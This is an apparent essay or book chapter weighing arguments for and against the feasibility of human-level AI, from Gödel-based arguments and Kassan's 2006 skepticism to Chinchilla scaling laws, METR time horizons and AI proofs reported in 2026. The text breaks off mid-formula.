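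The book's other example is that no exact formula gives the motion of several bodies under one another's gravity. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that NASA has nevertheless landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away, brought samples home, and used another spacecraft to push a different asteroid off its course. Approximate calculations were good enough for these missions. A brain is a much harder case than a few asteroids, but the example shows that engineers can sometimes achieve their goals despite a mathematical impossibility.

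Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They write that modeling the mind would require mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that a perpetual motion machine would break well-established physical laws, whereas AGI would break none. The comparison is also weak because brains are common and nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine.

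Rapaport instead likens the argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. It is true that no ladder can be long enough, but people can get there by rocket. Similarly, even if nobody can model a brain, engineers may be able to match it some other way.

### Predicting a brain and matching one

The first two steps of the argument rest on the assumption that engineers must reproduce the brain's behavior from a model that predicts it, which rules out other methods. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers want to match the brain rather than copy it. Human abilities also vary, so the machine only needs to fall within the human range.

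Simon also points out that forecasters cannot say far in advance exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. A program could likewise choose as intelligently as people do without predicting what any one person will choose, which also answers Eddington's objection. Simon also recalls the SP-1200, an electronic instrument from the 1980s that could not capture a human drummer's fine timing but that musicians still used to make real music. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) also separates simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for a person, and leaves open whether anyone could ever simulate a particular brain.

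Landgrebe and Smith answer, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". Such deviation matters to someone forecasting one person's decisions, but it need not make a machine less intelligent. Two perfect copies of a person would also soon diverge, because they would see and hear slightly different things, and both would still be as intelligent as the original. Landgrebe and Smith have also denied that they demand a perfect model. They say their point is that people cannot model even a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. If mastering new situations is the standard, a machine could meet it without anyone having modelled a parrot, and observers could find out whether it did by testing it.

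People also learn from limited samples of a changing world, since no childhood includes every situation the adult will face. If limited samples make every learner fail, people should fail too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* answers that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and defines intelligence as this ability.

That description overstates how well people manage. Simon points out that nobody can predict whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People rely on rules of thumb that usually work, and a computer can follow those too. Rapaport adds that a model must leave things out to be useful, because anyone who attended to everything would be unable to act.

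People's ability to handle new situations counts against the argument, because it shows that a physical system with limited experience can often do this well. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system, so limited experience cannot rule machines out. They also need the premise that the brain copes by some process no one could ever model or reproduce, which is the claim they set out to prove. The facts about training data do not establish it.

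### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument does start from a mathematical proof. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems mechanically. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The argument runs as follows:

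1. Suppose that some computer program captures everything a human mathematician can establish. The program then corresponds to a formal system, F.
2. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that in effect asserts that F cannot prove G.
3. If F proved G, it could also prove the opposite of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G.
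4. This is exactly what G asserts, so G is true, and a mathematician who follows the reasoning can see that it is true.
5. The mathematician has established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. Since F could be any consistent system, no program captures what the mathematician can do.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) makes a similar argument using programs. It considers an AI system that judges whether programs always finish running. The system may decline to answer, but it never makes a false claim. Someone then writes a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program finishes, the program runs forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once. An answer that the program finishes would therefore be false, so the system never gives it, and the program stops. Anyone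 who trusts the system can prove that the program finishes, but the system itself can never give that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time, where human-level means able to solve every problem that a person can provably solve. This is narrower than what Lucas and Penrose claimed. The person's proof assumes that the system is accurate, and a second AI system could give the same proof from the same assumption. The theorem does not apply to a system that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do, although the paper proves a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities.

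### Replies to Lucas and Penrose

The original argument also assumes that people can see that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional itself. As Aaronson explains in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, someone who claims to see that G is true is really claiming to see that F is consistent. A computer that is allowed to assume F is consistent can prove G too.

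It is doubtful that people can see consistency in this way. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson says he is very confident that the standard axioms for whole numbers are consistent. The usual axioms of set theory also seem consistent to him, but he has no idea whether they stay consistent when an axiom is added asserting that a certain enormous infinity exists. Mathematicians have believed in systems that later turned out to be inconsistent. If they judge consistency by trial and error, Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from doing the same.

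No one knows whether human mathematicians are consistent, either. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so it does not rule out a program that reasons as a fallible person does. Turing made essentially this reply in 1950, noting that there is no reason to require machines to be infallible when people are not.

Critics can also apply the construction to Penrose himself, using the sentence "Penrose will never assert this sentence." If he asserts it, it is false. If he never does, it is true, but he can never assert it, although his readers can. Nobody would conclude that his readers have a kind of intelligence he lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists a similar sentence, named after the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, among the objections to Lucas. A defender could reply that people know how a program works inside, so they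 can define exactly what it means for the program to assert something, but they cannot yet do this for a brain. Whether they ever could depends on whether the brain works like a program, which is the point in dispute.

Aaronson adds that some program could always simulate a given person. It could be a table of the person's responses to every question anyone might ask within a million years. The table would be finite, although far too big to fit in the observable universe. Penrose accepted this in a later book, but argued that the table would not be a proper simulation, because there would be no reason to believe any particular statement in it. Aaronson suggests that a better objection is the table's size, which leaves the question of whether a program short enough to write down could respond as the person would. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that question, and nobody knows how to prove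 that no such program exists.

### Penrose's physical proposal

If people can do what no computer can, something physical in the brain must make the difference. Aaronson credits Penrose with being almost the only critic of AI to suggest what it might be. Penrose proposes that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, exploit effects described by a still undiscovered theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. He thinks these effects allow the brain to do what no Turing machine, or even quantum computer, could.

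Aaronson sees no evidence that people can solve uncomputable problems. He also notes that the brain is hot and wet, so it is hard to see how delicate quantum states could last across long distances there. These are reasons to think the proposal unlikely, but they do not refute it.

When Penrose and Aaronson debated in 2016, Penrose set Gödel's theorem aside and argued from evolution. He said natural selection could not have given people a procedure for proving theorems, because theorems did not help anyone escape from saber-toothed tigers. It must instead have given them a general capacity for understanding, which he believes no algorithm can have. Aaronson answered that, in biology, claims that something could not have evolved have often turned out to be wrong. Even if evolution did produce a general capacity for understanding, it would not follow that no algorithm could have it.

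Parts of Penrose's physics can be tested. At the time of the debate, one group of physicists was working to test his idea that gravity causes quantum states to collapse. If they detected the effect, quantum mechanics would need revision. Penrose would still have to show that neurons use the effect, and that it allows them to do something no computer could.

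## The case that feasibility is unproven and AI research has no clear path

A person can reject every argument that AI is impossible and still doubt that anyone will build it. George Berger, whose doubts his friend MacLeod published in 2008, took this position. Berger had taught mathematical logic and had followed AI research since 1977. He found Searle's argument and others like it unconvincing, and thought technical developments would settle the question unless somebody found a better argument of principle. But he saw no conclusive reason to regard the brain as a computer, and he believed researchers were no closer to human-level intelligence than they had been in the 1950s.

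Even if a machine equal to the brain is possible in principle, promising that people will build one is also a claim about what people can learn and afford, and that claim needs its own evidence. Feasibility remains unproven until someone produces at least one of three things: a small working example, as the first airplane was for air travel; a theory from which engineers could derive a design; or a series of partial successes, each making the next easier to reach.

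### What AI researchers lacked in 2006

In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for Skeptic magazine, the computer scientist Peter Kassan argued that neuroscientists had no general theory of how the brain works, so engineers who wanted to copy it did not know what to build. Even basic knowledge of the brain kept changing. In thirty years, the estimated number of neurons had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion, and researchers had only recently learned that glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, do more than support its structure.

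The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Biologists had studied it for some forty years and had mapped its nervous system, but Kassan wrote that no one had turned the map into a computer model. He put the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 30 billion neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, which is about 100 million times as many neurons as the worm has and more than 100 billion times as many synapses. Researchers have since built partial models of worm and fly nervous systems, but in 2006 the lack of a worm model was a fair reason to doubt anyone who promised a simulated human brain soon.

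The worm is weaker evidence about whether a machine can match the brain, because Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without anyone having modeled a worm. Engineers also do not always need a theory first. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before physicists explained how heat engines turn heat into work.

Kassan also criticized researchers who ignored neurons and tried to program reasoning directly. This approach was difficult because ordinary language depends on knowledge of the world. He borrowed two sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", and in the other because "they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the group in the first and the committee in the second, although the grammar is identical. A program that works out the grammar before the meaning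 cannot tell who "they" are, and there is no obvious limit to the facts it might need.

The most ambitious attempt to supply those facts was Cyc, a project that began in 1984 under the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its staff entered everyday knowledge into a database by hand. Lenat predicted that by 1994 Cyc would contain 30 to 50 percent of the knowledge people share and be learning more by reading, and that by 2001 its knowledge would match a human's in breadth and depth. In 2002 the project's website still quoted Lenat as being on "the threshold of success". His main collaborator, R. V. Guha, had left in 1994 and later described the result as "a pale shadow of what had been promised".

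Some researchers expected faster computers to solve the problem. Kassan replied that even unlimited computing power would be useless: "The programs aren't ready to go, because there aren't any programs."

### The brain as a software project

Kassan also tried to show by arithmetic that no one could finish a simulation of the cortex. Suppose that each of its 10<sup>15</sup> synapses needs just one line of code. Microsoft Windows, probably the largest software product of the time, had about 40 million lines, so the simulation would be longer by a factor of

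10<sup>15</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup>,

or 25 million. According to figures that Kassan cites from the software expert Capers Jones, projects of about 12.5 million lines fail roughly two times out of three. Kassan concluded that the chance of completing something 25 million times as complex as Windows is "effectively zero". Jones had also never observed fewer than about 2.5 errors in every 125 lines. At that rate the simulation would contain

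(10<sup>15</sup> / 125) × 2.5 = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>

errors, or 20 trillion.

The sums are correct, but they assume that someone must write the brain's complexity by hand. Kassan conceded that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data for each neuron and synapse. He then called the distinction between program and data "unimportant", but his conclusion depends on it. A program can apply the same rule to each synapse in turn, and it needs no more code for 10<sup>15</sup> synapses than for the worm's 7,000, just as photo-editing software needs no more code to open a larger photograph. Jones's failure rates come from code that programmers wrote, where every line is a decision that someone can get wrong, so they do not apply to numbers that an instrument measures or a training procedure sets.

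Living brains also grow without a separate instruction for each synapse. The human genome has about three billion letters, so even if all of it described the cortex, there would be only one letter for about every 300,000 synapses. The genome must therefore encode general rules for growth, and experience determines much of the remaining structure.

Copying a brain would still require measurements that nobody knows how to make. Kassan estimated that describing one real synapse takes at least 10,000 numbers, so describing the whole cortex would take 10<sup>19</sup>. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain, but a network that only has to match the brain's abilities can use one number for each connection and learn that number from examples.

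Kassan considered such networks too, and thought them hopelessly small. He wrote that they typically had no more than 64 input units, and that a network with three layers of 64 units could have at most about 17 million connections. From this he calculated that the cortex was at least 600 billion times as complicated as any artificial network. The layout he describes actually has about 12,000 connections:

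(64 × 64) + (64 × 64) + (64 × 63) = 12,224.

The first two terms count the connections between neighboring layers, and the last counts those among the output units. Kassan's figure appears to be 64<sup>4</sup>. The correct number makes the networks of 2006 look even smaller beside the brain, which helps his comparison. But the comparison was a poor guide to what people could build, since by 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

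Kassan's remaining technical objection was that nobody could test a brain-like program. A grid of eight by eight black or white squares can show 2<sup>64</sup> patterns, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which is too many to try. The human eye has about 127 million light-sensitive cells, and even if each had only two states, the number of patterns would have more than 38 million digits. But engineers do not test ordinary software on every input either. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2<sup>128</sup> pairs, and testers try only a sample. Kassan's better point was that a trained network has no detailed specification and that programmers cannot repair it by correcting a faulty line. This makes it hard to guarantee what a network will do, but it does not prevent anyone from building one.

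### The comparison with the Wright brothers

Kassan ended by comparing AI to aviation. Within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, armies had used aircraft decisively in two world wars, airlines were carrying passengers around the world, engineers had invented the helicopter and the jet, and pilots had broken the sound barrier. In 1955, the founders of AI proposed that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Fifty years later, Kassan saw "nothing but promises and failures".

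Kassan counts aviation from its first success, in 1903, but AI from its first organized plan. People had worked on flying machines long before 1903, and a glider designed by the English engineer George Cayley carried a man in 1853. In 1902, a critic counting from Cayley's glider would have seen almost fifty years without powered flight, but would have been wrong to call the effort futile.

The comparison does support the more modest claim that AI researchers in 2006 had nothing equivalent to the Wrights' first airplane. Its first flight lasted only twelve seconds, but it carried a person under its own power, and later engineers had a working machine to improve. AI researchers had many programs that each did one thing well, but no machine with even a little general intelligence.

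### Lakatos's test

Kassan and Berger both called AI a "degenerating research program". The term comes from *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk by the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1973) about how to tell good science from bad. Lakatos argued that scientists work within research programs rather than testing theories one at a time. Each program has a core of central claims, a set of supporting assumptions, and methods for solving problems. When a prediction fails, researchers usually protect the core by changing a supporting assumption. Newton's followers, for instance, might explain a planet's unexpected motion by suggesting another planet was pulling on it.

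Every research program faces facts it cannot explain, so failures alone are not a reason to reject one. Lakatos called a program progressive if its researchers predict surprising new facts and then confirm them. The astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on schedule after both men had died. In a degenerating program, researchers change their assumptions only to fit facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialized society. When it happened in Russia instead, they invented an explanation.

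Berger and Kassan did not really apply this test, which would have required them to examine what each program predicted and what its supporters did when the predictions failed. Berger wrote that he had watched "one project, idea, and theory after the other fail", and Kassan complained that researchers pursued more and more irrelevant activities while the original goal receded.

Cyc is probably the best example the skeptics could have used. It rested on the assumption that general intelligence comes from manipulating symbols that stand for facts. When the early predictions began to look doubtful, the project's leaders changed the schedule. In a 1990 report they described three possible outcomes for the end of the decade, and even the best was only a foundation for "true A.I." in 2015. But Cyc's failure counts against that assumption, and neural networks rest on a different one. Kassan knew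 that the field contained several rival research programs but condemned them all together.

His complaint about irrelevant activities resembles another of Lakatos's ideas, the degenerating problem-shift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, this happens when researchers come to solve only problems that they created while working on the original one. Lakatos had in mind the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who began by asking how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos did not object to changing the problem if the new one was more important.

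MacLeod's readers disagreed about whether AI had drifted in this way. Peter Turney, an AI researcher, cited a program that used statistical analysis of a large amount of text to match human performance on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. He also mentioned a car that had driven itself through traffic for six hours in a Californian ghost town. Another reader replied that each of these programs works in a limited domain, that nobody succeeds in generalizing them, and that they end up as aids to human intelligence. In 2008 nobody could show that success on analogy questions would lead to anything more general. Since then, neural networks trained on far more text have learned to hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, so Kassan's "nothing but promises and failures" no longer describes the field.

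Lakatos would not have called for an end to the field in 2006, even if he had agreed that it was degenerating. He thought that a new program may need decades before it predicts anything, and that researchers can honestly stay with a degenerating program and try to revive it. He also held that there is "no refutation without a better theory". His test helps scientists compare the records of rival programs, but it cannot show that a goal cannot be achieved.

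### Climbing trees to reach the moon

Partial success can also mislead. In 1965 Dreyfus objected to two researchers who had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Throughout AI, he saw researchers quickly solve the simplest part of a problem, assume that the rest would follow, and then get stuck.

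Machine translation was one of his examples. By 1954 researchers had built a mechanical dictionary that replaced Russian words with English ones, and many thought a complete system was close. Over the next ten years, five American government agencies spent about $20 million on the work. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that there was no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard.

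Dreyfus was right about the pattern, but a method that has stalled has not necessarily reached its limit. He also thought computer chess had stalled by the early 1970s, as he expected from the limitations of digital computers, but Deep Blue won its match in 1997. Machine translation is now an everyday tool. We know that climbing trees cannot get anyone to the moon because we know how far away the moon is and roughly how tall trees grow. Researchers in 1965 did not know how far their methods could go or how far they needed to go.

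In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a post from about 2020, Brooks updates the comparison. He likens early AI research to flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to powered flight. He expects AI to change the world, as airplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to airplanes will ever make possible. That took rockets, which work on different principles.

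Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and he doubts that today's chemical rockets could put people into orbit. A short calculation shows why. The mass of a rocket at launch, divided by its mass when the fuel is gone, must be at least

e<sup>v/u</sup>,

where e is about 2.718, v is the speed the rocket has to gain and u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 9 kilometers a second, including losses on the way up, and the best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5. The ratio is therefore e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7. On the larger Earth, v would roughly double and the ratio would be e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. Engineers would have to fit the engines, tanks and crew into less than 2 percent of the launch mass. Two hundred years ago nobody knew enough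 chemistry and physics to determine which side of the line the real Earth was on. Brooks thinks that people are equally ignorant about how hard it is to build human-level intelligence.

This ignorance also counts against Brooks's own forecast. He writes that a hundred years of improvements to the basic design of current AI will not produce human-level intelligence, which will stay out of reach for a very long time. But if nobody can estimate the difficulty, he cannot know that existing methods will fail or that success will take so long. He admits that he held these beliefs before he found the analogy, so the analogy illustrates them without adding evidence.

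### Dividing the problem into parts

Langford also compared AI with the moon landing, which he called a relatively straightforward technical problem because there was little confusion about the kind of solution needed. Engineers could list the parts, such as a rocket, a landing craft and a supply of air, and test each one before the journey. Programmers normally handle complex software the same way, by dividing it into modules. For AI, Langford found many proposed sets of modules, often incompatible and obviously incomplete. He remarked that people confront the difficulty of the problem when they try to divide it.

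Winograd's sentences are a good example, because grammar and knowledge of the world look like separate modules, but a program needs both to decide who "they" are. Langford gives two more examples in *Machine Learning to AI*. Cyc's builders saw that intelligent beings use organized systems of concepts, so they built such a system, but they left out the ability to create one, which intelligent beings also have. Other researchers wrote programs that planned how to rearrange blocks on a table, and intended to deal with uncertainty later. The plans easily failed in practice because the robot did not always grip a block properly. In both cases, researchers had set aside something the rest of the system needed. Langford nevertheless expects machine learning to divide the problem better.

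The computer scientist Mark Humphrys (1997), in a Cambridge talk called *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, recommended that researchers begin with simple animals and work upward, since evolution took about three billion years to produce apes but only another two million or so to add language. Researchers had started with chess and mathematics because these impress people, and had ignored walking because everyone can do it. Robots were then at a very early stage, and Humphrys had heard that the losing player in that summer's robot football competition had scored all five goals, including three own goals.

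Humphrys did not think AI was impossible in principle, but he saw "no obvious way of getting from here to there". He compared the field to physics before Newton and guessed that it might need another one or two hundred years. He also expected his own approach to stall at roughly the level of *Homo erectus*, an early human species. People develop their intelligence by growing up among other people, whereas researchers build machines one at a time in laboratories. To get further, the machines would need to live together in large numbers and develop their own culture, and Humphrys thought a crowded planet had no room for this.

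The obstacle is less serious than Humphrys thought. Machines that exist as software can interact with one another without taking up living space. They also do not have to create their own culture, because people have written down much of theirs. Language models learn from that record, although it may leave out much of what children learn from living with other people. Humphrys did not consider this route, and his reasons for doubting that AI will happen apply mainly to the one he chose.

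### The burden of proof

"Nobody has shown that human-level AI is feasible" is a much weaker claim than "human-level AI is not feasible". In 1902 nobody had demonstrated either powered flight or a perpetual motion machine. But birds and manned gliders had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, while perpetual motion would have broken the law of conservation of energy. Human-level AI is more like flight because, as Rapaport pointed out, it would break no known physical law.

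People who promise human-level AI have to show how they will build it, and critics may fairly point out that they have not done so. But a critic who predicts that it will never happen needs evidence too. Berger mostly avoided making that prediction. Kassan made it when he called the goal a "mirage" and the quest "futile", but his evidence shows only that the methods of 2006 had not worked.

Repeated failure is still evidence. Chalmers, whom AI Impacts quotes, acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that this should make people revise their beliefs significantly. How far they should revise them depends on how soon they expected success. Suppose that someone in 1956 gave even odds that human-level AI was feasible. If q is the chance that researchers would achieve a feasible AI within fifty years, then after fifty years without it the person's confidence should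 fall to

(1 − q) / (2 − q).

| Chance of success within 50 years, if AI is feasible | Confidence in feasibility after 50 years without success |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 47 percent |

Fifty years of failure should have shaken anyone who believed the founders' promises, but made little difference to someone like Humphrys, who expected the work to take centuries. This is a problem for critics who say that intelligence is enormously hard to build, because the harder they think it is, the less they can infer from fifty years of failure.

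Something can be possible for decades before anyone knows how to do it. AI Impacts quotes an example from an earlier essay by Brooks, the detection of gravitational waves. Albert Einstein predicted the waves in 1916, the physicist Rainer Weiss sketched in 1967 a method that could detect them, and physicists observed them in 2015. In 1950 nobody knew how to detect them, but it would have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever would. Brooks also mentions controlled nuclear fusion, which he says has been forty years away for more than sixty years. Neither project had a working method in 1950, so a critic could not have used that fact to predict which would succeed first.

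## The case that learned systems have supplied a path

Langford wrote *Machine Learning to AI* in 2009, when more than fifty years of AI research had produced no general intelligence. His reasons for hope were that partial successes were useful and that computers were, or soon would be, powerful enough.

He recommended that researchers master one strategy, such as learning, before adding others, such as search, and check each time that the combination works on real problems. AI developers have since done roughly this, training networks to predict text and then training the same networks to hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Deep Blue's program was useful only for chess, but each later stage of this training starts from the weights that the earlier stages produced. To that extent, AI research has found footholds, which the glass mountain in the analogy lacks.

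### Training instead of programming

The developers of a language model write a fairly short program that defines a network and trains it on text. They don't type in facts by hand, as Cyc's staff did, or write a line of code for every synapse, as Kassan imagined programmers doing.

The training program divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

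Good predictions require knowledge of the world. Suppose a news story reports that a committee denied a group a parade permit because "they feared violence", and the next sentence begins "To calm the fears of the". The next word is more likely to be "committee" than "group", but a network can get such cases right reliably only if its weights capture something about what committees and protesters usually want. Programs that worked out the grammar first failed on Winograd's sentences, while trained networks handle them without anyone writing a rule. *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, a later post on Langford's website, argues that reducing prediction error pushes a network with many layers to develop useful internal abstractions.

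Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. A model can therefore learn to solve problems that nobody has solved for it, as long as a person or program can check the answers.

### The scaling law

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know in advance how large to make it and how much text to use. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the results:

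L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training.

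Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to criticize a model called Gopher. They calculated that a model a quarter of its size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better for roughly the same amount of computation. They then built that model, Chinchilla. The table applies the formula to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
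| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, including 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

A loss of 1.99 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among e<sup>1.99</sup>, or about 7.3, equally likely tokens. For Chinchilla the figure is about 6.9, and for a perfect predictor it would be 5.4. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, even though the difference between 7.3 and 6.9 looks small. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent, over seven points more than Gopher.

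The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Halving the error from limited size takes nearly 8 times as many weights, and halving the error from limited training takes about 12 times as much text.

Researchers have since corrected some of the details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the original data and found that the published constants fit them poorly and conflict with the results of the original paper's other two methods. For a model with 67 billion weights, the formula gives 4.1 trillion training tokens, while one of the other methods gives 1.7 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that different ways of counting the models' weights differed by up to 15.2 percent, but that the best-known result, about 20 tokens per weight, still held.

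The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of web pages and obtained exponents of 0.35 for both terms and an E of about 1.87. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per weight is the best ratio only for reducing training loss on a fixed budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller one on much more text. These corrections make the second decimal place in the table unreliable, but the experiment with Chinchilla confirmed the main prediction.

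The scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token. The formula has no term for general intelligence, and nobody has worked out how low the loss must be for a model to do a scientist's job. A model could reach the minimum loss and still lack abilities that people rarely put into writing. The scaling law therefore gives developers a reliable way to improve the next model's predictions, but it does not show that these improvements will lead to human-level intelligence.

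### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to useful ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the average time of the people who succeeded. METR then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve of the form

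p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>k</sup>),

where p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the length of the task for a person, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's time horizon.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people. AI systems are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

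In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR at first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew slightly more than threefold a year. Its updated estimates for 2026 put the pace at about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

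The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

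METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people whose performance sets the standard are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference is enormous. Naam compared an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80 percent success, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform on the companies' own work. The extrapolated horizon was 133 times the one implied by OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on a general index of AI ability, not measured by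 METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But even if Naam's ratios are several times too high, a model that can complete a day-long test task cannot yet be trusted with most real work of that length.

### Proofs of open conjectures

Time horizons compare AI systems with skilled people on tasks that take those people hours. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

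One was the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. For many optimization problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, nobody knows a fast way to find the best answer. Computer scientists settle for approximations, and the conjecture implies that it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

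Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with 371 other results. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson thought that no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward one for as long as he had known her. In messages he published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code".

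Another result concerned two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, each is a sum of products that take one number from every row and column. The number of products grows very quickly with n, but a shortcut computes the determinant in about n<sup>3</sup> steps. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a claim written VP ≠ VNP.

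On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least

exp(c (log n)<sup>4/3</sup>)

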